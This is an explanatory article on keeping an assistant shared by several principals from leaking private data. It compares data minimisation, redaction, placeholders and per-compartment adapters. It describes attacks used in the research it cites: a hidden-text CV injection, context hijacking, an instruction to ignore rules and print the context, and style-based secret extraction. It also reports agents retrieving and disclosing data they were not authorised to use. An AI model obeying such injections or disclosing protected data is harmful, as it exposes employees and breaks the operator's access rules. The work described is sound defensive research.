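# Should an AI model know less, or merely say less, to different principals?

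## Who an assistant serves, and where it can hold a secret

An AI assistant is a product built around a language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Most assistants began as tools for one person. Companies now also connect them to shared files, mail, calendars and databases, and let their whole staff use the same one, though not everyone on the staff has a right to the same information. If a personnel officer is allowed to see salaries but a shift supervisor is not, whoever builds the assistant has to decide how to keep the supervisor from learning a salary through it.

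Builders can keep the protected data from ever reaching the model that talks to the supervisor, so that the model knows less. Or they can rely on discretion, letting the model hold the data but instructing or training it to say less by not disclosing the data to some people. A middle course is to let the model read the data and use ordinary software outside the model to control what may leave.

### One assistant, three people

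Suppose the HR director, a team manager and an outside recruiter all use the same assistant at a firm of 40 people. One employee's record includes a salary of 84,000, medical leave until 14 March, and a note that the job may be cut. In February, the manager asks the assistant for the March shift plan. To plan the shifts properly, the assistant needs just one fact from the record, that the employee cannot work before 15 March. The manager has a right to that date. Only the HR director should see the salary, the medical reason and the note about the job, and the recruiter should get nothing from the record.

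The people an assistant works for are its principals, a word that AI developers borrowed from the economics of delegation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses it for those whose instructions Claude, Anthropic's model, should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three kinds of principal are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build a product on the model) and users. Trust decreases in roughly that order, though operators cannot override certain protections that users have. If the 40-person firm built its assistant on Claude, the firm would be the operator, and the director, the manager and the recruiter would be users.

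Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including the other side in a negotiation, another company's AI agent, a document or a search result. Claude is supposed to treat instructions inside such material as information, not as commands. A person's status depends on the role they play at the time. The recruiter is a principal of low rank when logging in to ask about vacancies, but an outsider when the director has the assistant write to them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews cases like this, where an assistant's work for one person involves someone else. It separates the questions of which principal the assistant represents, whether a given instruction is valid for that principal, and whether the resulting action stays within its authorised scope.

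OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a similar way. Fixed root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's own system messages, developers, users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted text carry no authority. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which reorganises the document around five values. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

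These rankings settle whose instruction wins. They do much less to settle who may learn what, because the director and the manager both stand on the "user" rung, and the operator has to supply the difference between them. The data format makes this harder. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers normally train models on conversations with one user role, so that a system serving several people has to flatten their messages into that role with a name in front of each. They write the missing problem down as choosing an action *a* that maximises

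Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*), subject to *a* ∈ *F*

where *Uᵢ* measures how well the action serves user *i*, *wᵢ* is that user's priority, and *F* is the set of actions that the access rules allow. The salary rule sits in *F* and not in the sum. However much the manager would gain from knowing the figure, the gain cannot outvote the rule. A model trained to please one user has no such separate place for the rule; it has an instruction somewhere in its text and a general habit of being helpful.

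### Where the record can sit, and how it gets out

A fact about the employee can be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. All users share the same weights, so if the firm trained its assistant on personnel files, the salary could surface in the manager's session as well as in the director's. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that encrypting the source records does not establish the privacy of a model that learned from the plain text.

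More often the record will be in the context, which is all the text a model can read while it produces an answer: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, and any saved notes. The model reads all of this as one sequence, so if a developer writes "confidential" above the salary, the word is just more text. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, starts from the fact that the model computes each piece of its output from trusted and untrusted text alike.

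Some assistants also keep a stored memory, made up of notes from earlier sessions that software copies back into the context when they seem relevant. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, singles out memory because it outlasts the session, so a note the assistant made while working for the director can come back while it works for the manager. A model may also be able to fetch data it does not hold by using tools, which are programs it can call, such as a database search or a mail client. Agents often have wider permissions than any one task needs. Even with an empty context, a model with a working login to the personnel database can look up what it doesn't know. Any design that relies on the model's ignorance therefore has to limit what the model can reach as well as what it has already read.

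The assistant can leak a secret through a tool call as well as through its answer to the manager. If it books the employee's absence in the team calendar as "medical leave", it tells the whole team, even if its reply to the manager reveals nothing. Search queries, messages to other agents and new memory notes can leak the same information. Lahjouji and Colaco's main criticism of current practice is that filters on the final answer miss all of these leaks.

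Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer. OpenAI does not show the full trace to users or developers, though they may get a summary. Hiding the trace from the manager does not erase it, so a logging system may still record the salary, and anyone who reads the logs may find it.

The last route is the hardest to see because the secret leaks through word choice and the form of the text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but when a second model saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given word in mind, it was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a workplace illustration, they describe a financial assistant that is told not to mention that its company is low on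 capital, and then fills a report on another subject with phrases like "running out of money".

An outsider can also attack the assistant through prompt injection, which means planting text in what a model reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Suppose the recruiter forwards a candidate's CV containing a line, in white type on a white page, that tells any AI reading it to add the team's salaries to its reply. The candidate needs no login and no contact with the firm's systems. The attack is possible because the model receives the CV and the director's instructions in the same sequence. Anthropic and OpenAI both direct their models to give such text no authority, but this is a rule about behaviour and doesn't remove the text from what the model reads.

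Whether any of these flows counts as a leak depends on who receives what, and why. Contextual integrity is the view that privacy means information flowing as the norms of its setting allow, rather than secrecy as such. Lahjouji and Colaco summarise what matters as the context, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms governing the transmission. The leave dates may go to the manager, who plans the shifts, but should not go to the recruiter, who might infer that a job is coming free. The word "medical" may go to the director and perhaps to whoever runs payroll. Every design requires someone to apply these norms. If the design keeps data away from the model, people write the norms down beforehand as rules about fields and roles. A discreet model has to work them out during a conversation, where it can see more of the circumstances but can also get them wrong.

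### Two tests for a kept secret

If the firm has decided that the manager may not learn whether the post is at risk, it could make either of two quite different demands of the assistant.

The stricter demand is noninterference, an idea from computer security. *AgentSecBench* gives the classical question as whether a change in a protected input can affect an output that someone observes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different text each time, and the condition has to compare probabilities. Write *s* for the secret's actual value and *s′* for any other value it could have had. Noninterference requires that

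P(output | request, *s*) = P(output | request, *s′*)

for every pair of values. "Output" has to mean everything the manager can observe, calendar entries included. If the equality holds, no amount of cleverness on the manager's part will extract the secret from the assistant, because the assistant would have behaved the same way had the secret been different.

Taken literally, the condition would also forbid a correct shift plan, since the plan must change with the leave dates. Security researchers therefore designate certain flows as permitted and apply the condition to the rest. For a given return date, the plan must then not vary with the employee's salary, the medical reason or the note. *Provenance and Authorization* proves a result of this kind for a system that answers from a personal archive. If two archives differ only in content that the policy excludes, the protected outputs have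 equal distributions. The theorem describes an architecture that is sufficient for this property, which a language model does not have by default.

Most tests of discretion make the looser demand. A judge, often another model, reads the output and looks for the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) describe such judges as searching for the secret word for word, in paraphrase, or directly implied. If the judge finds none of these, the model passes.

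An invented case of two lines is enough to show that a model can pass this test and fail the stricter one. Here is the employee's entry in the March plan, first with the post safe and then with the post at risk:

- "From 15 March: early shifts, trains the new starter."
- "From 15 March: early shifts."

Neither line states anything about the post, and a judge would pass both. But the text has changed with the secret, so noninterference fails.

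How much the manager could learn depends on how consistent the difference is. Suppose the model assigns the training in 60% of plans when the post is safe and in 40% when it is not, and the manager starts with no idea which is true. One plan lets the manager guess right 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. With 25 plans drawn independently, going by the majority gives the right answer about 85% of the time. Fairoze and colleagues build their attack on this principle. The attacker first queries the same public model with made-up secrets to learn how its writing shifts with each value, then collects ordinary answers from the real assistant and picks the value that makes those answers most likely. The eight models they tested refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. But the trained attacker recovered a two-digit secret every time from two of them, Claude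 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using their replies to harmless, unrelated requests.

A judge can also flag a leak when the model's output does not depend on the secret. A model that never saw the record might estimate from public pay surveys that the employee earns about 84,000. The judge would call that a leak, although the model would have written the same thing if the true figure were 60,000.

Noninterference is a demanding standard, and a firm need not apply it to every fact. A busy manager with no trained decoder will probably learn nothing from a missing half-line in a shift plan, so the looser test may be good enough there. That test gives less assurance when the reader is motivated, sees many outputs, or can run the same model themselves.

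### The shift plan under each design

The manager's request is the same in all three designs, and on a good day the resulting plan may be too.

| Design | What the model receives | What the manager gets | Can the plan vary with the secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing less | Staff names, skills, and "unavailable until 14 March" | A plan with the employee on shift from 15 March | No, if the selection of data ignores them too |
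| Discretion | The full record, with an instruction to give the manager only the dates | The same plan, and a refusal if the manager asks about salary | Yes |
| Outside software decides | The full record | A plan that software has cut down to names, dates and shifts | Yes, through who gets which shift |

In the first design, a filter removes the protected fields or replaces them with placeholders before the model runs. Noninterference then follows almost immediately, because a model cannot vary its output with a value it never receives. The "if" in the table still matters, because if the filter dropped employees whose posts are at risk from the list of possible trainers, the selection itself would carry the secret. The weights, memory and tools must also be free of the protected information. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that gives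 each user their own context, tool responses and memory, and calls the result non-interference among users. That would keep the director's session from leaking into the manager's, but the manager's own session could still query the personnel database if someone had left that permission on.

The designs differ more visibly when the manager asks a follow-up question, such as whether the employee's job is safe. A model that knows less can truthfully answer that it has no information. A discreet model has to decline in the same way for every employee. If it confirms that other jobs are safe but refuses to discuss this one, the manager can infer the answer. Software that checks for forbidden words would let that refusal through, because it contains none. To prevent the leak, the software would have to substitute a standard reply regardless of what the record held.

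The model would handle some requests better if it used the note. Suppose the manager wants this employee to lead a project that starts in April. A model that has read the note could steer the manager towards somebody else, so that the team doesn't lose its lead halfway through. Its advice would then depend on whether the post was at risk, which noninterference forbids. No design can use the note to help the manager and also guarantee that the answers the manager gets are independent of it.

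## The case for keeping data out of the model's input

Nobody can talk a model into revealing something it never received, however many times they try. Getting a model to withhold something it has received is much harder. If the assistant holds the employee's full record, it has to refuse every question about the note, however the manager or an outsider words it. If it slips once in a hundred attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting the note.

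Keeping data out of the model's input also protects it regardless of why the model would have leaked it. Anthropic makes this point about credentials, such as passwords and access keys, when it describes how it contains its own agents. If a credential never enters the closed-off environment where an agent runs, it can't be leaked from there by a user, an attacker, or a model that finds a "creative" path by itself. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which reports a test of a commercial credential vault, concludes that a company can't rely on a model to enforce secrecy, whatever instructions it gives the model.

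A model that receives no data can't plan shifts, so its input has to include the return date but leave out the salary, the diagnosis and the note. Researchers have tried filtering data before the conversation starts, filtering it when a search fetches a document, and replacing private values with placeholders.

### Choosing the data before anyone speaks

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) considers a personal assistant that holds a user's profile and deals with outsiders on the user's behalf, for instance to book a table. If the whole profile is in its context, the assistant has to judge whether to answer each question, and an outsider can exploit that by misrepresenting the situation. In one example, the outsider claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they learn everything, including the user's age. One model disclosed the age, reasoning that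 this was a small concession given the threat.

They call this context hijacking. They consider it harder to stop than ordinary jailbreaking, in which someone tries to talk a model out of a fixed safety rule, because nearly all personal information is right to share in some setting. A doctor needs a patient's medical history, for example, so an attacker who wants it only has to persuade the model that it is dealing with a doctor.

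Their remedy splits the assistant in two. A minimiser runs first. It is a language model too, and it receives the task in the user's words, the profile, and a general directive to share what the goal requires. It goes through the profile field by field, decides whether the task calls for each one, and copies out those it allows. A second model then holds the conversation with only those fields. If *t* is the task, *R* the full record and *q* whatever the outsider asks, the two steps are

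*D* = *M*(*t*, *R*)

answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *D*)

where *M* is the minimiser, *A* the conversational model and *D* the data that passes between them. The outsider's words *q* are missing from the first line. They can still hijack *A*, but *A* has only *D* to give away.

To test this, Bagdasarian and colleagues generated 20 fictional profiles with 26 fields each and wrote eight tasks, from a restaurant booking to a social worker's questions about depression. Google's Gemini Ultra labelled which fields suited each task, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. The table shows the share of private fields each assistant protected on an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks.

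| Model | Full profile, plain questions | Full profile, hijacking | Minimised, plain questions | Minimised, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

The questions were multiple-choice, and a lucky guess didn't count as a leak, so every failure in the last two columns is a field that the minimiser wrongly passed on. With open-ended questions on the full set of fields and tasks, where only a refusal counted as protection, Gemini Ultra under hijacking scored 84.2% with the minimiser and 31.3% without. All of these models are old, and a current one might resist hijacking better when given the full profile. But the minimiser's advantage doesn't depend on the model's age, because the model mostly doesn't have the answer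 the hijacker is asking for.

The minimiser also withheld some information the task needed. On plain questions, Gemini Ultra supplied 98.9% of the appropriate information with the full profile and 88.7% with the reduced one. This loss may shrink as models improve. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models could manage with more of the private detail removed from a prompt. For cases where needed information is still withheld, Bagdasarian and colleagues propose escalation, in which the assistant asks the user, who can approve the release of one more field.

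A vaguely worded task weakens protection more. When the researchers gave the system only a general domain, such as health care, instead of a specific task, average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, and for film recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. The minimiser can't select the data a task needs if nobody has specified the task. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) still lists this among the open problems of data minimisation, since people give agents tasks in ordinary language rather than as a list of fields.

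At the 40-person firm, the design suits the recruiter very well. When the director has the assistant write to the recruiter about a vacancy, the minimiser picks the data for that letter before the recruiter has said anything. The design suits the manager less well. Bagdasarian and colleagues treat the user as trustworthy and the outsider as the threat, but the manager is a user and words the task. A request for "a shift plan that takes everyone's pay into account" goes straight to the minimiser. The firm would therefore first have to apply its access rules in ordinary code, so that the minimiser chooses only among fields the manager may see. Escalation requests from the manager's tasks would also have to go to the director, because managers shouldn't approve their own access.

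### When the useful fact and the secret share a field

Even then, a minimiser that can only keep or drop a field can't handle the shift plan properly. The record has one entry for the absence, "medical leave until 14 March". If the minimiser keeps it, the planning model receives the medical reason, and if the minimiser drops it, the model puts the employee on shift on 3 March. The plan needs a derived value, "unavailable until 14 March", which software works out from the record without including the reason.

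*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to AirGapAgent that replaces personal data with less specific values. For a travel booking, its filter turns a home address into "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age into "adult". The filter is a language model that receives the raw data and a list of rules for the domain. It does not receive the assistant's query or any outsider's message, so it is more isolated than AirGapAgent's minimiser, which reads the task.

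Another model drafts the rules beforehand from sample conversations, some harmless and some hostile. The lists came to 54 lines for insurance, 109 for travel and 203 for real estate. A personnel department could read and correct a list of that length, but it can't do that with a judgement a model makes afresh in each conversation.

Passing a coarser version of a field led to far fewer leaks than passing the whole field. In attacks on a travel assistant built on GPT-5, an adapted AirGapAgent leaked in 67.3% of cases and the newer system in 5.5%. Derived values don't account for all of that difference, because the newer system also strips free text from incoming messages. In a wider run of the travel tests, the data filter alone reduced leaks from 88.5% to 29.3%. But AirGapAgent's keep-or-drop filter did worst, at 76.2%, on private data that the trip required, where it had to pass the whole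 field.

The firm would also run into the leaks that remained. Sometimes a rule allowed a broad field, such as recent insurance claims, and the underlying record held free text with amounts and items in it. A leave field that reads "until 14 March, knee operation, phased return" would cause the same problem. In another case, the user asked the assistant to tell a manager about being unavailable, and the assistant emailed the manager the holiday details as well. No outsider was involved, and the assistant had the details because it was planning the trip.

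A database query can produce the derived value for the shift plan without a language model, by copying the end date of each absence and omitting its type. But it has to omit the type for every kind of absence. If the planner receives "on holiday until 9 March" for one employee and "unavailable until 14 March" for another, the manager can infer from the missing reason that the second absence isn't a holiday.

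### Redacting documents after the search

A query like that works because the date has its own column. Much of a personnel office's information is in emails, meeting notes and letters, which assistants usually reach through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and pastes them into the model's context. A common way to protect sensitive details in these passages is to paste them in whole, with an instruction not to disclose certain things. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) instead redacts the passages before they enter the context.

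In their system, someone writes the rules in plain language, for example that patients' names must stay hidden. Software cuts the documents into passages and attaches each rule to the passages closest to it in meaning. When a question comes in, the search fetches the relevant passages along with their rules, and a language model edits the passages to comply. The redacting prompt never contains the question, which a second prompt then combines with the edited text. Al Masoud and colleagues state the general principle that a prompt whose output goes straight to an untrusted person must not contain both unfiltered data and that person's unfiltered words.

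They tried two ways of editing. The extractive method replaces sensitive words with blanks, while the other method rephrases the whole text so that it complies. They had a model write 20 short articles full of mildly sensitive detail, along with 120 rules and a set of questions that can be answered without breaking any of the rules. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. The injection was a template that told the model to ignore its instructions and print everything it had received. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer kept, and a rule counted as broken if a telltale word, such as a doctor's name, appeared in the answer.

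With the rules and the raw text together in one prompt, the score was 0.50 for honest questions and 0.20 under injection. Rephrasing scored 0.73 and 0.59, and extraction scored 0.83 and 0.78. The paper's headline gain of up to 58% is extraction's improvement under injection, from 0.20 to 0.78, which is 58 percentage points.

In every design, the injection generally made the answering model drop its task and recite its context. Redaction helped because it left less in the context to recite. The 0.78 therefore mostly measures the redactor, which left more than a fifth of the rules broken. These models are weak by current standards, and a stronger redactor would probably miss less, but Al Masoud and colleagues did not test one. The scoring may also slightly overstate the system's protection, since it relies on telltale words and would miss a paraphrased disclosure. Answers to honest questions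 also lost some useful content, with completeness falling from 0.69 to 0.60 under extraction.

Suppose the firm's files include a note saying that the employee is "on medical leave until 14 March; post under review in the spring restructuring". Extraction would give the planning model something like "on ▇▇▇ leave until 14 March; ▇▇▇▇▇". This hides the type of leave and the review, but the second blank appears only for people whose posts are under review, so the model's input still depends on the secret, and its plan may too. Rephrasing the note as "away until 14 March" avoids the blank, so in this case it protects the employee better than extraction, even though extraction scored higher in the test.

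The search can also reveal information, because it runs on the unredacted text. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a police database that hides the names of minor offenders. Someone asks what John Doe did, and the system replies that a man failed to pay for parking. The reply omits the name, but the user can infer that the man is John Doe because the search looked for him. Similarly, a manager who asks about this employee and the restructuring could infer a connection just from getting a result. To prevent that, the firm would have to keep the restructuring papers out of the collection that the manager's session searches.

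### Stand-ins for values the model only has to carry

A model can use some private values without knowing what they are. For example, a coding agent that has opened a file must refer to the file's location in its next command, but it can use a substitute name, called a placeholder, as long as some software translates it back to the real location.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a translator of this kind, which runs on the user's own machine, between the agent and the company that hosts the model. A file path like `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` reveals the user, the organisation and Bob's dismissal. The model instead receives something like `REPO_ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf`. Passwords and keys are replaced with random values in the same format. A table on the machine maps each stand-in to its real value. When a command runs locally, the software restores the real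 values after checking that each stand-in is in the table and that the file is within the permitted folders.

SlotGuard's stand-ins keep the shape of the original values because agents rely on it. On 200 workflow tasks, four models completed between 93.5% and 100% with the raw text. When Xia and Park replaced private values with generic labels, all four fell to 2.5%. With labels that named the type of value, they completed 20.5% to 38.5%. With SlotGuard, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-3.3-70B did as well as they had with the raw text, while gpt-5.4 fell by 2 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 10.5. The drop in completed tasks therefore depends almost entirely on the stand-in's form.

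In the privacy tests, SlotGuard hid all 20,814 characters that Xia and Park marked as sensitive, across 9,229 file locations, and all 852 credentials that they planted. Labels by type leaked 23.5% of the same credentials, because some appeared in pieces that a reader could put back together. The researchers knew where the secrets were in these tests. On 30 new file names, the fixed rules alone caught 40% of the sensitive ones, and an additional small local model caught the rest. Xia and Park state that SlotGuard does not stop an injected instruction from sending data out. The model can put a stand-in into a harmful command, and the local software may fill in the real value.

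SlotGuard protects the user from the model's host, and the user gets the real values back. The firm could use the same method to keep staff names from an outside provider. The model would schedule EMPLOYEE_7, and the manager's screen would show the name. But if the salary went in as SALARY_7 and appeared in the plan, the same step would show the manager the real figure, 84,000. A firm with several principals therefore needs software that checks who will read the text before restoring any values. It is easier to leave the salary out of the input, since it isn't needed for the plan.

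Credentials are the data best suited to placeholders, because a key is an arbitrary string that only has to reach the right service, and nobody reasons about its content. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can reveal it as well as use it. The paper proposes giving the agent a narrow permitted action instead of the key, with a trusted program carrying out the action. Commercial products already use similar designs. Docker's agent sandboxes give the agent a dummy value such as "proxy-managed", and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real credential into requests to services named in the configuration. Anthropic keeps the access tokens for custom tools in a vault and routes the calls through a proxy. 9to5Google reports that the agent in Google's Chrome browser can sign in to sites without direct access to the stored passwords.

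Keeping credentials in a proxy protects them, but not the data they give access to. The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* (2026) also has a proxy, and an attacker who takes over one of its agents can use the proxy without getting the credentials. If the firm's proxy will fetch any personnel record on request, an attacker can get the salary without the database password.

The return date shows where the method stops working. A model that reads "EMPLOYEE_7 is away until DATE_3" can't tell whether the employee can work on 10 March. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, sort private values along this line. For a card number only the format affects the answer, so they encrypt it into another number of the same length and decrypt it afterwards. But if someone aged 50 who earns 500,000 wants a retirement plan, the advice depends on both figures. For these they add random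 noise, under a guarantee called metric differential privacy. For any two true values *x* and *x′*, and any noisy value *y* that the model might receive,

P(*y* | *x*) ≤ e^(ε·d(*x*, *x′*)) · P(*y* | *x′*)

where d is the distance between the true values and ε sets how much the noise may reveal. Measure salaries in thousands and take ε = 0.1. A given noisy figure is then at most 1.5 times as likely if the employee earns 84,000 as if the employee earns 80,000, so nobody can tell those two apart with any confidence. Compared with a salary of 44,000 the limit is about 55 times. The noise can blur the exact pay and still let the model learn roughly how well paid someone is, which is good enough for retirement advice. It's no good for a rota. A noisy return date puts the employee on shift on the wrong day, so the model has to have the true date, without the reason.

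### Something still has to read the whole record

All of these systems contain a component that reads the private data to filter it, and that component is often a language model with the usual weaknesses. One could fairly object that this only moves the problem. Whether moving it helps depends on what else the component reads and what happens when it makes a mistake.

A prompt injection can make a model leak a secret only if the secret and the attacker's text are in the same context. Google says that exposure to untrusted web content makes the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. A filter can read every secret in the firm without that risk if no outsider can put text into its input.

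| Component | What it reads | What it never receives | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser of Bagdasarian and colleagues | Task and whole profile | The outsider's messages | It passes on a field the task didn't need |
| Data filter of Abdelnabi and colleagues | Raw data and fixed rules | The assistant's query and the outsider's messages | It passes on too much detail |
| Redactor of Al Masoud and colleagues | Retrieved passages and rules | The question | It leaves a name in the text |
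| Translator of Xia and Park | Prompts, files and command output | No text is off limits | It overlooks a private value |

The translator in the last row does read untrusted text, but its core is ordinary pattern-matching code, which does not follow instructions planted in that text. Its optional language model may only suggest what to hide, and code checks each suggestion.

One can also reverse the arrangement and give no secrets to the component that reads hostile text. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports from a page anyone can edit. A fresh model with no files and no network access reads the page and answers one question about it, and software reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker who takes over that model completely can only choose which of the three words the main agent receives, which conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The firm could handle the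 recruiter's CVs the same way. A model with an otherwise empty context would read each CV and answer whether the candidate has a forklift licence, so the white text asking for salaries would reach only a model with no salary data.

The separation fails if the private data contains planted text. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume the profile is trustworthy, and Al Masoud and colleagues concede that a malicious passage in the collection could switch off their redaction. A personnel archive may contain such text, since applicants and employees wrote a good part of it. The firm can avoid the risk for dates and names in database columns by filtering them with code, but for letters and emails it has to trust either the archive or the redactor.

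Filters also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. If the minimiser lets the note through, only the planning model's discretion protects that one item, but the manager can't cause this by rewording a question to the planning model. The firm can find such mistakes before anyone exploits them, because the filter's output is text that an auditor can compare with the rules. It is harder to notice when the filter removes information the planning model needs. If the filter drops the return date, the planning model has no sign that anything is missing and will put the employee on the rota for the first week of March.

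Agents often retrieve information that a filter has removed from their input if they can still reach it elsewhere. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents only the material a task required, such as the item, date and reason for a product return, but left more sensitive sources within reach, such as the order history in a logged-in account. The website's form included a field for information that the permitted material didn't contain. The agents tended to search the other sources for it, where they picked up further private details and entered some of them in the form's optional boxes. Across three agent frameworks and six models, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%, without any injected instructions. Telling the agents to keep to the permitted sources only partly helped, and it cut the share of tasks they completed to 30%.

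The firm's scheduling software might well require a reason for each employee's absence. If the assistant still has its login to the personnel database, it can look up the reason and enter it. To prevent this, the firm would have to replace that login with one that gives access only to names, skills and dates, and make the reason field optional.

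## Separate weights for separate principals

Filtering a model's input doesn't stop the model from revealing facts it learned in training. Suppose the 40-person firm trains its assistant on ten years of personnel letters to draft new ones in the house style. The manager could then open a session with no documents and no database login, type the first half of a letter about the employee's pay, and let the model complete it. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) warns that users could easily trick a model trained on a whole clinic's records into leaking what their role doesn't allow them to see. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici) describes the same risk for any organisation that trains on restricted documents. The Pentagon, which plans to train models on classified data, will face it too.

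The firm can divide the weights the same way it divides the data. It first sorts its documents into compartments, each of which only certain people may use. It then makes sure that no user's session runs on weights trained on a compartment closed to that user.

### Counting models and adapters

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each set of access rights. The director's model would learn from everything, the manager's from rotas and project files, and the recruiter's from advertised vacancies.

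The number of models can become unmanageable, though. If a firm has ten compartments and grants access to each one independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of rights, and each might need its own model. Training them all would mean processing each compartment's documents 512 times, since half of the sets include that compartment. Real firms need fewer models. Forty employees can't have more than 40 different sets of rights at once, and five clearance levels that each include the levels below produce only five sets. But moving one person to a new project may create a set that nobody had before, which means training another model.

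Adapters reduce the count to ten. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software can attach to a model or remove. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers and the adapter has rank 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The firm trains one adapter on each compartment and attaches those the user has a right to.

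### One adapter for each body of data

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind. When a query arrives, a small statistical model ranks the adapters by how closely the query resembles their training texts. The system then removes the adapters the user isn't allowed to use and attaches the highest-ranked of those left. *AC-LoRA* (2025) also selects adapters by similarity and permission.

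To measure separation, Fleshman and colleagues treated each of 21 websites as a compartment and trained adapters for four open models of about 7 billion weights each. They gave each model the first half of a document from the training data and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so a score of 1 means it can recite the text. Mistral scored 1.9 when the user had rights to the document's source website and 28.2 when the user didn't.

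The 28.2 doesn't prove that the model knew nothing from the barred website. In that condition the model ran with another website's adapter, and a wrong adapter can make predictions worse than no adapter at all. The original models had also probably been trained on some of these public pages already. The stronger evidence is that the adapter in use was never trained on the barred website. This separation also lets the firm delete a document by retraining one adapter, which Fleshman and colleagues found up to 80 times more efficient than training on the whole collection again.

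Jayaraman and colleagues turn this into a definition. A security domain, their term for a compartment, is a set of records that all require the same credentials. A response is "relevant" to a user if only the common weights and the weights for that user's domains produced it, and access control is correct if every response is relevant. The definition depends on which weights were used and not on what the response says, so it is closer to noninterference than to having a judge search an answer for secrets. It assumes that users can't fool the login system.

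Their audit then checks whether the software does what the design promises. An auditor logs in as two users with different rights and sends both sessions the same questions from the first user's domain. One measure is the gap in the quality *U* of the answers:

gap = |*U*(*q*, rights *i*) − *U*(*q*, rights *j*)|

On a set of short factual questions divided into ten topics, the gap in word-for-word accuracy was about 0.50. The other measure uses membership inference, which tests whether a model's behaviour reveals that a text was in its training data. With one domain's adapter attached, the auditor tries to tell that domain's training texts from another's. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect accuracy would score 1. Most scores were 0.97 or higher. If the same adapter had learned both domains, the model would have responded similarly to both sets of texts, and the score would have been closer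 to 0.5.

One letter can contain both the return date and the diagnosis, so sorting whole documents into compartments can't separate them. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes "revealing" adapters that learn from the raw data and "defended" adapters that learn from a masked or noisy copy. The director's session would load a revealing adapter and the manager's a defended one. The masking has to be right before training starts, because anything it misses becomes part of the manager's adapter.

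### What combining adapters costs

Ten adapters can replace 1,024 models only if they still work when a user needs several at once. In tests so far, they mostly haven't worked well together. Fleshman and colleagues tried averaging the two or three highest-ranked adapters instead of using only the top one. The table gives the perplexities (lower is better).

| Model | Right adapter barred | Top adapter | Top two averaged | Top three averaged |
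|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

The two top-ranked adapters included the right one in 82% to 88% of cases. Even so, three of the four models predicted the text worse with two adapters averaged than when the user had no access to the right one, so a user with more access rights would have got worse answers from those models than a user with fewer.

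Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve a user who has access to several domains. *Activate* switches on all the relevant adapters and averages their effects as the model runs. *Merge* combines their weights beforehand into one adapter for each combination of domains that somebody needs. *Union* trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination. With two domains on Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy gap on the factual questions was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union. With more than two domains, Activate suffered "catastrophic performance degradation". Merge degraded less, but it also got worse with each adapter added.

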